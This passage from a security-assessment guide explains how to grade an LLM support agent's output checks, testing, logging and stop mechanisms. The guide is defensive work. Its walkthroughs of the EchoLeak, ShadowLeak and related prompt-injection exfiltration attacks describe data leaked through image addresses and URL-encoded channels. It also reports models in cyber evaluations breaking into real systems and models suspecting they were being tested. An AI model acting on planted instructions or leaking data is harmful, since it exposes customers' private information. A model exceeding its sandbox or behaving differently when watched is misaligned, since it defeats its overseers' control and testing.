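| 4 | Adaptive attackers have also tested the arrangement | Attempts and successes at forging a sender, carrying a token from one email to the next, widening a delegated permission, and planting files for a program with stronger credentials |
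| 5 | The shop also retests after every change, watches for misuse and revokes tokens automatically | Test dates that match changes to tools and permissions, and a drill that measures how long a revoked token keeps working |

A deployment at any of these levels can have a rotation schedule that meets v1.0-C9.4.3, but having one doesn't raise its level. For the Level 3 test, the tester should present the revoked token directly to the database because, as Cline's experience showed, a screenshot of a management page is not enough.

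The third arrangement is enough for the agent that drafts product descriptions. The agent acts only for the retail group, so it doesn't need to distinguish between customers, and an account that can read the catalogue and save drafts matches the authority of the people it serves.

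## Grading checks on what the agent outputs

Even with a separate token for each customer, the support agent can send information to the wrong place. It reads the customer's own address, may remember earlier conversations, and may send its reply to someone she copied in. Output validation means checking what the model produces before another system or a person uses it.

Whatever receives the model's output should treat it as untrusted input. MITRE starts from this premise in its catalogue of software weaknesses, and advises running generative AI components without special privileges. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns that a browser may run malicious content, a database may run a query that an attacker influenced, a script may execute a harmful command, and a server may request an internal address. The shop's replies go to customers' mail programs, and some also go to employees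 or to the refunds agent. Checks on tool arguments protect the database and the payment provider, but not these recipients.

### Three checks on one reply

Suppose the shop still uses the shared key, and the man asks about his former partner's order. The agent produces a message with a recipient, an order number and a polite sentence saying that the parcel will reach 14 Mill Lane on Thursday. The shop can check this message in three ways:

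| Check | Question | What the check needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Does the message match the schema, a fixed description of its fields? | The schema | Pass |
| Content | Does it contain secrets, links or code? | Patterns and lists of forbidden items | Pass, unless postal addresses are forbidden |
| Authorisation | May this recipient have this information? | The verified recipient and the owner of each item | Fail |

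Checks on a reply's format are easy to automate. Spring, a framework for Java programs, can compare a model's reply with a schema and return any error to the model, with up to three attempts by default. Retrying works well when the reply is missing an order number. The shop shouldn't return the error when a check blocks a reply for disclosing information, because the message could help a model under prompt injection find wording that passes.

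Content checks are harder to get right. The shop can't forbid all postal addresses, since customers ask where their parcels are going. It could search each reply for every address in its database except the sender's. This would catch 14 Mill Lane but miss "the flat above the bakery", and it might block a legitimate reply about a gift to a friend. SecureLayer7 reports that attackers get around output patterns by paraphrasing, encoding or switching languages, and considers such patterns useful only as a tripwire.

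A supplier can have both of these checks and still lack the third. In one requirement, FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, calls for checks on format, malicious patterns, sensitive data and inappropriate content. The reply to the man could pass reasonable versions of all four. An assessor should therefore ask separately how the program decides who may receive what.

### Tracking where information came from

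The authorisation check needs facts that aren't in the reply. The words "14 Mill Lane" look the same whether they came from the man's order or his former partner's. Data-flow tracking solves this by labelling each piece of information with its source, as CaMeL does for tool calls.

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches such records to everything its agent reads. Lin and colleagues point out that a filter outside the agent's program receives a proposed action but not the text that led to it. Their records give the type of source and how far to trust it. To check a reply, the shop also needs to know who may read each item.

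Let $R(x)$ be the set of people who may read item $x$. If a reply depends on items $x_1, \dots, x_n$, only people who may read all of them should receive it:

$$R(\text{reply}) = R(x_1) \cap R(x_2) \cap \dots \cap R(x_n)$$

The program sends the reply only if every recipient is in this set. The man isn't in the set for his former partner's order, so the program doesn't send the reply.

A model combines everything in its input, and nobody can reliably tell which record influenced which sentence of a reply. The safe assumption is that the reply depends on the whole input, but a check that assumes this would block even the harmless reply "your parcel is late" if the input contained one stray record from another customer.

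A token for each customer largely removes this problem, because every order in the input then belongs to the person receiving the reply. The shop's standing instructions are also in the input, so the shop should write them as if any customer might read them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) similarly recommends treating prompts as settings that an attacker may recover, and keeping secrets out of them. If a reply needs other people's records, an action-selector lets the program fill in the address from a record whose owner it has checked.

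Some exceptions are reasonable. The number of parcels delayed today depends on every customer's orders, but the shop may be willing to tell anyone. Alpay and Alpay call this permitted leakage. Someone has to define each exception, and an assessor should read the list, because a careless exception can defeat the rule.

### EchoLeak

An authorisation check also fails if it overlooks a recipient. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and files. Copilot's answer went to the right employee, but displaying it could send confidential data to an attacker. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack in steps that come down to this:

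1. The attacker sends an employee an email whose instructions read like an ordinary business request. Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer, with confidential data in the image's web address. Its output filter removes ordinary outside links but misses a less common way of writing them.
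4. The employee's application tries to load the image automatically. It blocks unknown sites but trusts a Microsoft service that can fetch outside addresses, and that service passes the request to the attacker's server.

The attacker's server is a recipient because it receives whatever the image's address contains. A check of the employee's name alone would have approved the answer.

The output filter failed because it covered fewer notations than the application could display. The AI output filter in Drupal, a web publishing system, can fail in a similar way. It handles HTML by default, and a developer has to switch on another mode if the output will appear as Markdown, a simpler way of formatting text. Assessors should therefore test a filter together with the program that displays its output. The list of trusted sites failed because it covered the first site contacted but not the final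 destination. For each site on such a list, an assessor should check whether it forwards requests.

Aim Labs discovered the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, which required no action from customers, and both disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

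Ravia (2025) announced the discovery for Aim Labs in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to click anything the attacker sent. Much of the attack was already known. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a prompt injection in an email put inbox data into a link that the user had to click. Microsoft fixed it that July. Willison wrote in June 2025 that he had seen the same kind of leak in a dozen products. These cases show that the attack works on real products, but not how often criminals use it.

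### Leaks after EchoLeak

In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) explained in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that it blocks known ways of sending data out, including images and certain untrusted links, and looks for variants of each reported flaw. Other routes still turned up:

- Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Agents could email the user's own inbox without approval, which seems safe, but images in those emails could leak data when the user opened them.
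- The Cloud Security Alliance carried an account of another Copilot leak, which began when the user clicked a link. Copilot made dangerous HTML harmless only after it had finished its answer. The browser had already displayed the unfinished text and acted on it.
- In ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent visit an address that contained inbox data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's employer might find no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

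A broader rule can be simpler to enforce. Checkmarx, a security company, quotes Google as stating that Gemini doesn't display any images from outside addresses. The shop could send its replies as plain text and remove every web address that its own program didn't insert. Customers would lose little, because the program can still add the courier's tracking link.

An agent that browses the web is harder to contain. Willison reports that OpenAI now offers a Lockdown Mode that limits outbound requests to stop the last step of a leak. But Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* argues that even permitted addresses can carry a message. An attacker could teach the model a code in which each address stands for a piece of information. If the attacker can see which of 1,024 pages the agent visits, each visit conveys $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. Three visits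 can distinguish about a billion messages, which is more than enough to encode a postcode. The support agent doesn't browse, and the shop has good reason not to add browsing.

### Ordinary code or a second model

The shop could also use a second model, called a judge, to read each reply and decide whether to send it. A judge may recognise "the flat above the bakery" as an address, which a pattern would miss. Ordinary code takes less compute and can't be persuaded to approve a reply, but it catches only what someone thought to describe.

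Lin and colleagues combine rules with a judge to check tool calls. The rules give each proposed call a risk score between 0 and 1. The program approves calls with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends only the rest to the judge. If the judge is unsure, the program uses a further prompt to assess whether the user's intent or an injection probably caused the call. The shop could treat replies similarly by sending approved templates straight out and having a judge read only free text. If a tenth of its 10,000 monthly replies contained free text, it would pay for 1,000 judgements a month.

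An attack that works on the agent can also work on the judge. Lin and colleagues' judge reads the agent's recent reasoning, which provides useful context but may include the attacker's words. SecureLayer7 advises against showing a judge the user's original input. The shop could instead give the judge the draft reply and facts from its own records, such as the verified recipient and the owner of each order. This reduces the judge's exposure but doesn't eliminate it, because a prompt-injected agent can copy a sentence addressed to the judge into the reply.

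Published miss and false-alarm rates for judges that screen replies seem scarce. Lin and colleagues report that their system reduced the attack success rate by about 42% on average and unsafe behaviour by about 38%. Those figures are for four layers of defence together, so they don't show how many attacks the judge missed. The evidence for ordinary code is more direct, because a code check on replies was the only defence that held in the evaluation with more than 20,000 attacks. However, that check only had to protect three secrets, which is easier than detecting an address that can appear in many forms.

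A shop that uses a judge therefore has to measure its miss rate, which is the share of forbidden replies it lets through, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of legitimate replies it blocks. The shop should measure misses on replies from real attacks on its agent, and false alarms on old replies that employees know were correct. Suppose the judge misses 4% of leaks that testers wrote by hand, but 60% of leaks from attacks that also target the judge. If the agent leaks in 6% of attacks, the shop would estimate from the handwritten leaks that 0.24% of attacks succeed. For attacks that also target the judge, the rate would be 3.6%, which is 15 times as high.

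### Evidence for each level

Chapter 7 of OWASP's AISVS 1.0 covers output control. The requirement numbers below come from *C07 モデル動作、出力制御、安全保証 (Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance)*, a partly Japanese copy that appears to follow an earlier draft, so they may differ in version 1.0. The listed requirements are all at verification Level 1 or 2, so they would apply to the shop, which chose Level 2.

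Assessors should grade whether a reply gives information only to recipients who are entitled to it. Recipients include any server that the reply causes a program to contact.

| Level | State of the output checks | Evidence to look for | Draft AISVS requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No check, or only the prompt forbids disclosure | The agent's instructions | None met |
| 2 | Form and content checks, a judge, or an authorisation check that misses some outputs | A list of everything that receives output, with the checks on each route | 7.1.1 (match a schema), 7.1.3 (treat output as untrusted), 7.3.2 (find and redact personal data) |
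| 3 | Code outside the model checks every recipient before anything leaves or appears on screen | Refusals of well-formed replies that contain another customer's data, an extra recipient or an outside image | Also 7.3.8 (prevent automatic requests to attackers' servers) |
| 4 | Adaptive attackers have also tested the checks | Attempts and successes, false alarms on genuine replies, and results with the judge switched off | The same, with test results |
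| 5 | The shop also retests after every change, watches for blocked replies and stops the agent if they surge | Test dates that match changes to the agent and to the programs that display its replies, and a drill of the automatic stop | Also 7.6.2 (alert when violations exceed a threshold) |

Meeting the draft requirements isn't enough for Level 3, because none of the requirements in the chapter checks whether the recipient is the owner of the data. That check fits better in the standard's chapter on access control. Requirement 7.3.2 could even be counterproductive, since redacting all personal data would remove a customer's own details from a reply she is entitled to.

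The list at Level 2 should include less obvious receivers of the agent's output. AppSec Labs, which tests software security, asks its clients about logs, notifications and generated documents as well as the main interface. HITRUST, whose framework many organisations use for security certification, includes policies in its assessment of output controls, but a policy can't replace this list.

Level 4 needs a test that also catches paraphrased leaks, which Alpay and Alpay's search for a marker misses. Their definition of leakage suggests one. Before each attack, the shop tosses a coin to choose which of two invented addresses to put in a dummy customer's record. A tester who sees only the reply then guesses which address it was. If the replies reveal nothing, the tester will be right about half the time. If the tester is right in 65 of 100 runs, roughly 30 replies probably revealed the address,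 since the tester would guess right in about 35 of the other 70.

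## Tests and monitoring that count as evidence for a score

To support a claim of Level 4, the online shop might give its assessor a written policy, a printout of database permissions, a clean test report, a hired attack team's findings and six months of logs. The assessor has to decide what, if anything, each of these proves about the attack on the former partner.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

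The table lists the evidence from weakest to strongest. Its example is the rule that the agent may look up only the sender's own orders.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | The shop has chosen the rule and made someone responsible for it | Whether anything enforces the rule |
| Configuration | The database key has the right permissions on the day of the inspection | Whether the setting works, and whether another route avoids it |
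| Passed fixed test set | This version of the agent withstood a known list of attacks | How it would respond to other attacks |
| Adaptive red-team exercise | How often people who knew the rule got around it, with the time and access they had | What a more patient or inventive attacker could do |
| Production records | The control was running in real use and refused particular requests | Attacks that nobody tried or noticed |

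This order suits defences that depend on the model. For a limit enforced in ordinary code, one test in which the code refuses a forged lookup is better evidence than 1,000 emails that the model declined to act on.

Production records rank highest because they come from the real agent handling real mail. They can't replace an attack exercise, though, because a vulnerable agent also has clean logs if nobody has attacked it. The records are most useful when they contain refusals. If the policy engine refused 14 refunds last month and each one breached a limit, the assessor knows that the engine was running and what it stopped.

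### Isolation that nobody had checked

A setting counts as evidence only if somebody has checked it. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by having them break into fictional companies in closed test environments. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that models in these tests had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines connected, and neither company had noticed. Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. It acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

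The shop could make the same mistake with the sandbox around its refund code. A tester can check for it within minutes by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low instead of very low. The company explained that recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. An assessor can likewise lower a grade when an incident exposes an unchecked assumption, even without proof that the control is worse than it seemed.

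### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each hostile email fools the shop's agent with probability $p$, regardless of what happened with the others. The probability that at least one of $n$ emails succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.5%, a tester who sends 100 emails has a 61% chance of seeing every one fail and reporting a clean result. An attacker who sends 1,000 emails to the same agent has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

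A clean result does limit how high $p$ can be. If all $n$ attempts fail, the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 failed attempts, the bound is about 1%. That may still be too high for an agent that anyone can email, because at a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

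The same formula shows that logs with no recorded leaks are weak evidence. If the shop receives 20 hostile emails a month and sees no leak in six months, the bound is 2.5%, assuming it would have noticed every leak. If it would have noticed only half of them, the bound rises to 4.9%.

The attempts also have to be independent. Sending one email 300 times tells a tester a lot about how the agent handles that email but little about how it handles others. Thirty different emails sent ten times each count as somewhere between 30 and 300 independent attempts, depending on how much the agent's response to the same email varies.

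### Why a clean run doesn't cover an adaptive attacker

Even with perfectly independent attempts, the bound applies only to the kinds of attack the tester sampled. Let $p(a)$ be the success probability of attack $a$ and $D(a)$ the share of tests that use it. The tests estimate an average:

$$\bar{p} = \sum_a D(a)\,p(a)$$

An adaptive attacker instead looks for the attack with the highest $p(a)$. Suppose a tester draws from 1,000 wordings, of which 999 never work and one works 80% of the time. The average success rate is 0.08%, and 300 random draws would produce no success 79% of the time. After such a run, the shop could correctly report an upper bound of 1% on the average, even though an attacker who found the one working wording would succeed 80% of the time.

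Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a coding agent that withstood 72 attack scenarios run ten times each, or 720 runs. A researcher's targeted attack then worked 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. The 95% upper bound on the attack success rate from the original runs would be 0.4% if all 720 were independent, and about 4% if the ten runs of each scenario always agreed. The operator could not have predicted the targeted attack's success from either figure.

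### The US hijacking evaluation of January 2025

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, measured the effects of new attacks and repeated attempts. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI reports testing the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking simulations, which they were not designed for.

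CAISI also compared one attempt with 25 on five harmful tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The formula would predict almost 100% if every task had the same 57% success rate per attempt, but the rates varied widely between tasks. A task that almost never succeeds in one attempt may still fail in all 25, which lowers the average.

CAISI recommends looking at each task separately, partly because some tasks do more harm than others. An average gives an innocuous email to a stranger the same weight as the theft and deletion of a user's files. So the shop should report separate rates for leaked addresses, undeserved refunds and misleading replies.

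A later model shows the same gap between formula and measurement. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. It overstates the danger from plain repetition when applied to an average rate, but an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than it predicts. An assessor should ask for rates measured at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating them from the single-attempt rate.

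### Attack success rates in 2026

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and the best current models resist known attacks much better. Most of the recent figures come from system cards (the reports developers publish with new models) or from security companies.

VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's July results on an indirect-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of its December results. *FrontierBreach*, a November benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, hides attacks in business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

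| Model and test | Attempts | Safeguards outside the model | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Off | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| The same | 200 | Off | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same | 200 | On | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Not stated | 0.2% | Schneier |
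| The same | 15 | Not stated | 2.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not stated | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan tracker | 15 | Not stated | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Gray Swan tracker | 15 | Not stated | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, FrontierBreach | 5 | Not stated | 2.4% | PromptArmor |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierBreach | 5 | Not stated | 7.6% | PromptArmor |
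| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, FrontierBreach | 5 | Not stated | 10.0% each | PromptArmor |
| Grok 4.5, FrontierBreach | 5 | Not stated | 91.4% | PromptArmor |

The choice of model matters, since attacks on the weakest models in these tests succeeded more than 90% of the time. Small differences between models are weaker evidence. PromptArmor reports margins of error of about four percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so its results don't establish which of the two is safer.

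Results also depend on the choice of test. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, but in 10.0% with only five attempts on PromptArmor's. Developers benefit from low figures, and PromptArmor advertises its benchmark as having the highest attack success rates against leading models. The shop should give more weight to whichever test better resembles answering customers' emails.

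There may be no published injection test that matches how an agent is used. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about injection tests. Anthropic covered tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, OpenAI covered only connections to outside services, and Google had published none. A result for coding can't be used as a result for email, because Claude Opus 4.6 performed very differently at coding and at operating a screen.

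A supplier can also make a model look safer by reporting how often single attempts succeed rather than how often attacks succeed within several attempts. For Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, but 11.4% of single attempts succeeded in a November contest listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The contest used different attacks, so the figures don't contradict each other, and a supplier could truthfully advertise the lower one.

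Safeguards around the model, such as filters, can greatly reduce the share of attacks that succeed. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of several browser environments. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. These rates are per attempt, so by the formula an attacker who used all 100 attempts could still have up to about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. If a supplier doesn't state which safeguards were used in a test, an assessor should ask whether the shop will have the same ones. A company that uses a model through its own program may not get the safeguards built into the developer's browser extension.

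Anthropic reported no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is 2.3% for scenarios of the same kind.

Public contests still find weaknesses in every model tested. The Decoder reported that in a spring 2025 contest, about 3.4% of 1.8 million attacks succeeded and every agent failed at least one test. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and broke all of them at least once.

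Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The shop can reduce the problem by writing its test emails like old customer mail and giving its dummy customers believable names and order histories.

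### When to test again

When the model, prompt, tools or data change, some test results expire and others survive.

| Change | What is no longer established | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How the agent, or a filter or judge built on that model, responds to attacks | Adaptive attacks, error rates of filters and judges, legitimate tasks |
| Prompt | How the agent responds to attacks | A fixed test set at once, then adaptive attacks |
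| Tool | That every route to an action has a limit | Forged calls, combinations with existing tools, checks on what the tool's credential opens |
| Data source | That the defences cover everything the agent reads | Injections planted in the new source, lookups of records the customer may not see |

Changing the model doesn't affect what the database key can open, so the shop needs only a quick repeat of the forged lookup. Results that depend on the model take much more testing to renew. If attacks succeed 2% of the time before an update and 4% afterwards, the shop would need about 1,100 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 attempts on each, it would expect four successes before and eight after, a difference that chance could easily produce.

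Fixed test sets are weak proof of security, but they are useful for monitoring. The shop can run one every night at little cost. If attacks that the agent reliably withstood last week start to succeed, something has changed, perhaps through an unannounced model update, and staff can order the larger test.

The shop should also retest on a schedule, even when nothing has changed, because attackers improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models scored too well on commonly used tests for those tests to reveal further differences. OpenAI trained another model to search for new attacks instead. If a supplier offers the same test set every year, the results may show only how well known its attacks have become. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that developers don't accidentally include them in training data.

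### What a log has to record

If a customer complains that the shop gave away her address, staff have to find the email that caused it, and a copy of the agent's reply is not enough for that. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users usually see only an agent's final response, so an attack can carry out a harmful action without leaving any sign of it there. For example, the attacker's email might have the agent send the address in one message and an ordinary apology in the next.

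To reconstruct the leak, staff need these records under a common reference number:

- the time, and the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy rules;
- everything the model read, including stored memory and tool output, with the source of each item;
- every tool call the model requested, with its exact arguments;
- the policy engine's verdict and the values it used, such as the day's refund total;
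- the identity of the credential and the customer it stood for, but never the credential itself;
- what the tool actually did, such as the payment provider's transaction number;
- every reply with all its recipients, and the name of anyone who approved an action and what that person saw.

The model's written reasoning can also provide evidence. Anthropic used it to establish that one of its models had recognised a real system and carried on. But the model can leave out what influenced it, so its explanation doesn't prove the cause.

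An assessor can test the log by picking a refund from last month and asking an employee who didn't build the agent to explain it from the records alone. The employee should be able to identify the email, the rule that allowed the refund and the card that received the money. The assessor should also check the payment provider's list of refunds against the log. Any refund without a matching log entry means that a route to the money bypasses the log.

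The agent's account must not be able to change or delete these records. They contain home addresses and private letters, so the shop also has to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them. If the shop deletes the emails after 30 days and a customer complains after 60, staff will know what the agent did but not why.

Complete records are of little use until someone reads them. Anthropic had kept the transcripts of its three incidents and could reconstruct them in detail, but it didn't discover the incidents until late July, though the earliest dated from April. The shop needs alerts for events that should never happen, such as another customer's record appearing in the model's input, and should occasionally plant a dummy record to check that the alert reaches someone.

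### Testing the stop mechanism

A stop mechanism limits damage only from the moment it takes effect. If a compromised agent takes $v$ harmful actions per minute, the number of actions before it stops is

$$N = v\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

Suppose the agent leaks four customers' addresses a minute, the shop notices after 15 minutes, an employee takes four minutes to decide, and the switch takes one minute to work. By then, the agent has leaked 80 customers' addresses. An instant switch would protect four of those customers, while an alert after one minute would protect 56. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the same day it found the first suspicious transcripts, but by then at least twelve weeks had passed since the earliest incident.

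A demonstration in which somebody presses a button and the screen says "stopped" tests almost none of this. A useful drill could run as follows:

1. Testers set up dummy customers and have the agent issue a £1 refund to one of them every few seconds.
2. They trigger the automatic stop by exceeding a limit. In a separate trial, they ask whoever is on duty to stop the agent by hand, preferably at night or on a weekend.
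3. They measure the time from the first forbidden action to the last one in the payment provider's records, not in the agent's own log.
4. They look for work that continues elsewhere, such as queued refunds, automatic retries, scheduled jobs, other running copies and agents that received a message before the stop.
5. They present the agent's tokens directly to the database and the payment provider, which should refuse them.
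6. They restart the server to make sure that the agent doesn't start again on its own.

The switch has to cut off the agent's tools and revoke its tokens without the model's cooperation. If the agent runs tools on the provider's servers, as with Anthropic's web search, the testers also need to check whether they can cancel a request already under way.

Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already sent. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the registry removed it. The drill should therefore also have the shop's staff, after stopping the agent, use the log to list every customer whose address it sent outside the shop and contact them.

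## Combining the scores, and whether they predict breaches

Suppose an assessor using the illustrative scale gives the online shop's support agent 2 for injection defences, 4 for tool limits, 1 for credentials, 4 for output checks and 3 for monitoring. Managers and customers often want one number instead of five. The assessor could report the average, 2.8, or the lowest grade, 1.

With these grades, the man who emails the shop about his former partner's order learns nothing from the reply. The program refuses to look up another customer's order, and the output check would block the answer if the lookup succeeded. But the shop still keeps an administrator key in the agent's instructions, and a freelancer who helped write them has a copy. If the man gets that copy, he can query the database from his own computer and read her address. The other four controls can't stop him, because his query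 never passes through the agent.

The shop can afford one of two projects. It can replace the key with a separate token for each customer and have outsiders attack the new arrangement, which would raise its credentials score to 4. Or it can raise its scores for output checks and monitoring to 5.

| | Injection | Tools | Credentials | Output | Monitoring | Average | Lowest | Does the copied key still work? |
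|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.8 | 1 | Yes |
| Replace the key | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.4 | 2 | No |
| Improve output checks and monitoring | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 1 | Yes |

Both projects raise the average to 3.4, but only the first one protects the former partner's address.

### Averages, minimums and profiles

Besides hiding a weak control behind a strong one, an average treats the step from Level 1 to Level 2 as equal to the step from Level 4 to Level 5, although the levels only have an order. The two projects in the table tie at 3.4 only because of how the levels are numbered. If the top level were numbered 6 instead of 5, the second project would average 3.8 and rank above the first, which would stay at 3.4. If the bottom level were numbered 0 instead of 1, the second project would average 3.2 and rank below it.

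The lowest grade doesn't depend on those distances, and in this example it also identifies the right project. But it leaves out most of the assessment, so an agent graded 1 on everything gets the same score as the shop's agent today. The shop could also improve four controls without changing its score.

*Agent security readiness rubric*, a scoring guide for agents, uses both the total score and the lowest score. It scores agents on five criteria, each worth 0 to 3 points. An agent is ready for production if it has at least 13 points and no criterion below 2. With 10 to 12 points and no criterion below 2, it is acceptable if there is a plan to fix its remaining problems. An agent with a 0 or 1 on any criterion is not ready. Since five scores of 2 add up to 10, the lowest score determines whether an agent may run, and the total determines only whether it needs a plan for fixes.

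The shop's agent would fail because the guide grades tools and credentials together. A score of 2 requires checks on every tool call as well as credentials that work for only one task, so the shop's tool limits can't make up for its key.

A profile lists all five grades, so it keeps the most information. But profiles are harder to compare between suppliers than single scores, and two customers may read the same profile differently. A sensible report would print the profile, mark the lowest grade and leave out the average.

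### When one control makes up for another

If the shop replaces the key, its lowest grade becomes the 2 for injection defences. A manager who follows a minimum rule would spend the next budget on those defences, perhaps on a design so restrictive that the agent can't complete many of its tasks. That would give the former partner little more protection, because with the new key even a fooled model couldn't open her record.

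A weak control matters less if an attacker also has to get past a strong one. Suppose control $i$ fails against a given attack with probability $f_i$, independently of the others. If the attacker has to get past all of them, the attack succeeds with probability

$$\prod_i f_i$$

If each control instead guards a separate route and the attacker can try every route, the probability is

$$1-\prod_i (1-f_i)$$

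If two defenses fail independently, one 5% of the time and the other 50%, an attacker who must get past both succeeds 2.5% of the time, while an attacker who needs only one of them to fail succeeds 52.5% of the time. The average of the two grades is the same in both cases, and so is the minimum, so neither score reflects this difference.

An assessor can take this into account by grading harms. For each harm $h$, they list the routes $R(h)$ by which an attacker could cause it. On each route $r$, they take the highest grade $g_c$ among the controls $C(r)$ that would prevent the harm. The result for the harm is the lowest of these route grades:

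$$G(h)=\min_{r\in R(h)}\;\max_{c\in C(r)} g_c$$

The formula is an illustration, like the scale itself. For the support agent it gives these results:

| Harm and route | Controls that could prevent it | Today | Replace the key | Improve output checks and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's address, by email | Injection defences, tool limits, credentials, output checks | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Stranger's address, by copied key | Credentials | 1 | 4 | 1 |
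| **Result for the address** | | **1** | **4** | **1** |
| Undeserved £40 refund that the rules permit, by email | Injection defences | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The grade of 2 for injection defences still matters for refunds, where no other control on the list would block the request. Monitoring is missing from the table because it can limit how many refunds an attacker gets but can't undo the leak of an address.

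This method assumes that the controls on a route fail for different reasons and that the assessor knows every route. A second model doesn't count as another layer if the same wording would fool both. Even the people who build a system can overlook a route. Microsoft's Copilot leaked data through an automatically loaded image, and Cline's nightly job loaded files that a stranger could plant. If the assessor isn't confident that the list of routes is complete, the minimum score is the safer choice, because the weakest control may be the only one on a route that nobody has noticed.

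### Whether two assessors agree

None of these calculations helps if a second assessor would have given different grades. The percentage of cases on which two people agree can be misleading. Suppose two assessors each examine the same 12 agents and each pass ten. They agree on nine passes and one failure, which is 83% of the agents. But two people who each passed ten agents at random would agree 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

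$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

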